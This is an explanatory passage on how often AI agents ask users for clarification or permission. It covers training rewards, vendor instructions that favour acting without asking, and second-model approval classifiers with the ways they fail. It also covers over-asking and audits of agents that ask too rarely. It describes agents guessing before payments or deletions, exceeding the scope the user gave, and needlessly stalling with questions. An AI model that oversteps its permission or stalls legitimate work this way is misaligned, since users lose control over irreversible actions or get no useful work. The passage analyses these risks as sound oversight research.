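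Several projects report success with more careful rewards. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded both the timing and the content of questions, which raised task success and shortened conversations. *Asking What Matters* rewarded a model for questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. The model asked fewer questions than GPT-5, and agents given the answers achieved 88% of the result they got from complete instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 project that automatically rewrote precise requests as vague ones and trained an agent that asked only when necessary.

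The number of questions alone is a poor measure of success. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, across vague and complete instructions. Other methods asked roughly as often but judged much less accurately. An agent that always asked would get a perfect score on the vague instructions but be wrong about all the complete ones.

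Bao and colleagues found that asking more questions did little to help their agents. When they warned an agent doing booking tasks that the customer's reply might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a sentence went missing, but its success rate hardly changed. They also took 150 conversations at a point where an important detail seemed to have gone missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the missing words improved the agent's results, and a single request to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain. Asking every time something was inaudible recovered only 12%. The exact figures are uncertain because an audit found that 45 of the 150 conversations had wrong labels, and in the other 105 a single request recovered 25%.

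A training method that gives credit for individual steps helped more. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. The training then compares attempts that reached the same situation, so an attempt that asked for the missing day and succeeded gets more credit than one that booked without it and failed. When 40% of the customer's sentences could go missing, the smaller of two models completed 76.8% of bookings with this method and 72.0% with the standard one. Trained this way, it asked more questions than agents trained by other methods but needed fewer customer replies per conversation.

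The models were small, the customers were simulated, and the researchers trained several versions only once. The results still suggest that developers can train agents to ask well if the training environment includes a user who answers. That takes extra work, because a second model has to play the user in every attempt and behave enough like a real one.

### Instructions to keep going

Developers who build products on a model can also change how often it asks through instructions included with every task. For those who want more independence, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 offered a sample instruction with the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and record it for the user to read afterwards. The stated reason is that the agent can always adjust later.

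That is often true of a draft or a change to a program, but not of a payment or a sent email. The same guide recommends that agents ask at a lower level of uncertainty before paying for something or deleting a file than before running a search. A developer who follows only the first piece of advice would build an agent that also guesses before payments and deletions.

Because users can reject changes to their code, Cursor instructs its agent to make an edit and show it as a proposed change rather than ask whether to go ahead with a plan. The user still decides, but after the work is done. This saves time when the plan is good, because the user answers one question instead of two. When the plan is bad, the user has to read a finished change to find out, and the agent's work is wasted.

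OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* keeps the advice to favour action but adds limits. The agent should stop to ask if the scope of the task changes significantly, if something concrete blocks it, if a decision belongs to the user, or before anything irreversible or destructive. It should also check that it has authorisation and state its assumptions. This is close to separate rules for missing facts and missing permission. Developers can also give the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that does not depend on the answer. Waiting for an answer then delays the work less, so under the cost rule the agent can ask more often.

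OpenAI included this advice because GPT-6.2 Astra, by default, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. So models may still ask questions after training, and a developer's instructions may suppress them. OpenAI also advised developers using GPT-5.5 to specify when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. Products built on the same model can therefore have different thresholds for asking, and users may never see the instructions that set them.

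### Approval without a person

Products can also reduce interruptions without improving the agent, either by approving actions automatically or, as in Cursor's classifier mode, by sending risky-looking actions to a second model.

Suppose a second model checks all 200 of the earlier agent's daily actions, 2 of which are harmful. It stops 90% of the harmful actions and mistakenly stops 1% of the harmless ones, and the user reviews everything it stops. The user then sees about four requests a day instead of 200, and nearly half of them are harmful, which gives the user good reason to keep reading them. If the user catches 85% of the harmful requests, about 0.47 harmful actions get through each day, compared with 1.4 when a tired user reviewed all 200.

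The calculation depends on the second model catching what the agent missed. If both models make the same mistakes and the second stops only half of the harmful actions, 1.15 get through each day. The second model also has no more information about the user's unstated wishes than the agent has. It could confirm that the order for 200 chairs from Supplier B follows the manager's instructions, but the instructions don't mention that 80 of the chairs could arrive later.

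A second model's approval counts as the user's permission only if the user has agreed to delegate that kind of decision. Users may turn on automatic approval to avoid interruptions, without thinking about whether it should cover payments or messages to customers. The company that sets the second model's strictness also has an incentive to make it lenient, because users notice a needless block immediately but may not discover a harmful action for weeks.

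### The case against asking too much

Asking less can sometimes improve safety as well as profit. As an invented example, suppose a car that relies on its own judgement at dark traffic signals causes one collision in 10,000 crossings, while a car that stops to ask is hit from behind once in 2,000 stops. Over 10,000 crossings, asking every time would cause about five collisions to prevent one, even if the responders never made a mistake. The blackout showed that cars waiting for answers can also block ambulances and fire engines.

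Needless questions also take time away from important ones. *LHAW* gives evaluators three signs of over-asking: the agent repeats a question, asks for something the task already states, or asks at least three questions and gains little from the answers. The first two are clearly wasteful, but the third is harder to judge in advance because an agent may reasonably ask about a risk that turns out not to exist.

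Too many requests can remove the protection they are meant to provide, because a user tired of approving harmless actions may turn on automatic approval, which also lets through actions that need human review.

### How to detect a bad reduction

An operator can check whether a new version of a system asks for help too rarely by looking at situations where the old version would have asked and the new one acts alone, and measuring how often the new one makes mistakes.

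Suppose the old version of an agent asked for help in 10,000 recorded situations, and the new version asks in only 1,000. The operator draws a random sample of 900 from the other 9,000 and has experts judge what the new version did. With the costs in the first worked example, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 3%. If the experts find 9 mistakes, the error rate is 1%, and dropping those questions was right on average. If they find 90, the rate is 10%, and mistakes cost an average of $10 per situation, compared with $3 for asking.

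The experts should also break the results down by type of situation, since a good average can hide a dangerous type. Checking the rate of serious mistakes takes much larger samples. Suppose a mistake is 5,000 times as bad as a question and the responders are almost never wrong, which puts the threshold near 0.02%. Even if the operator found no mistakes, it would need a sample of about 15,000 situations to be 95% confident that the rate was below that. For rare events such as encounters with school buses, companies will have to rely on simulations and staged tests as well as records.

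*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a similar test for agents that manage software systems. The test covers 69 task families, each with 32 versions of the instructions, and five agent-model combinations. It counts how often an agent changes the wrong target or goes beyond what the user asked for, and how often it asks, refuses or defers. Both counts are necessary because an agent could score perfectly on the first by never acting or on the second by never asking.

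Companies that use agents can run this kind of check themselves, because they have records of what their agents did. Outsiders cannot do the same for robotaxis, because they would need to know in which situations cars used to request help and what happens now that the cars act alone. The companies withhold even the help rate. Collision reports are not enough, because they omit near misses and do not show whether an earlier version of the software would have requested help. California's quarterly reports from July 2028 will cover technicians and fleetwide failures, but not the situations in which cars have stopped requesting help.
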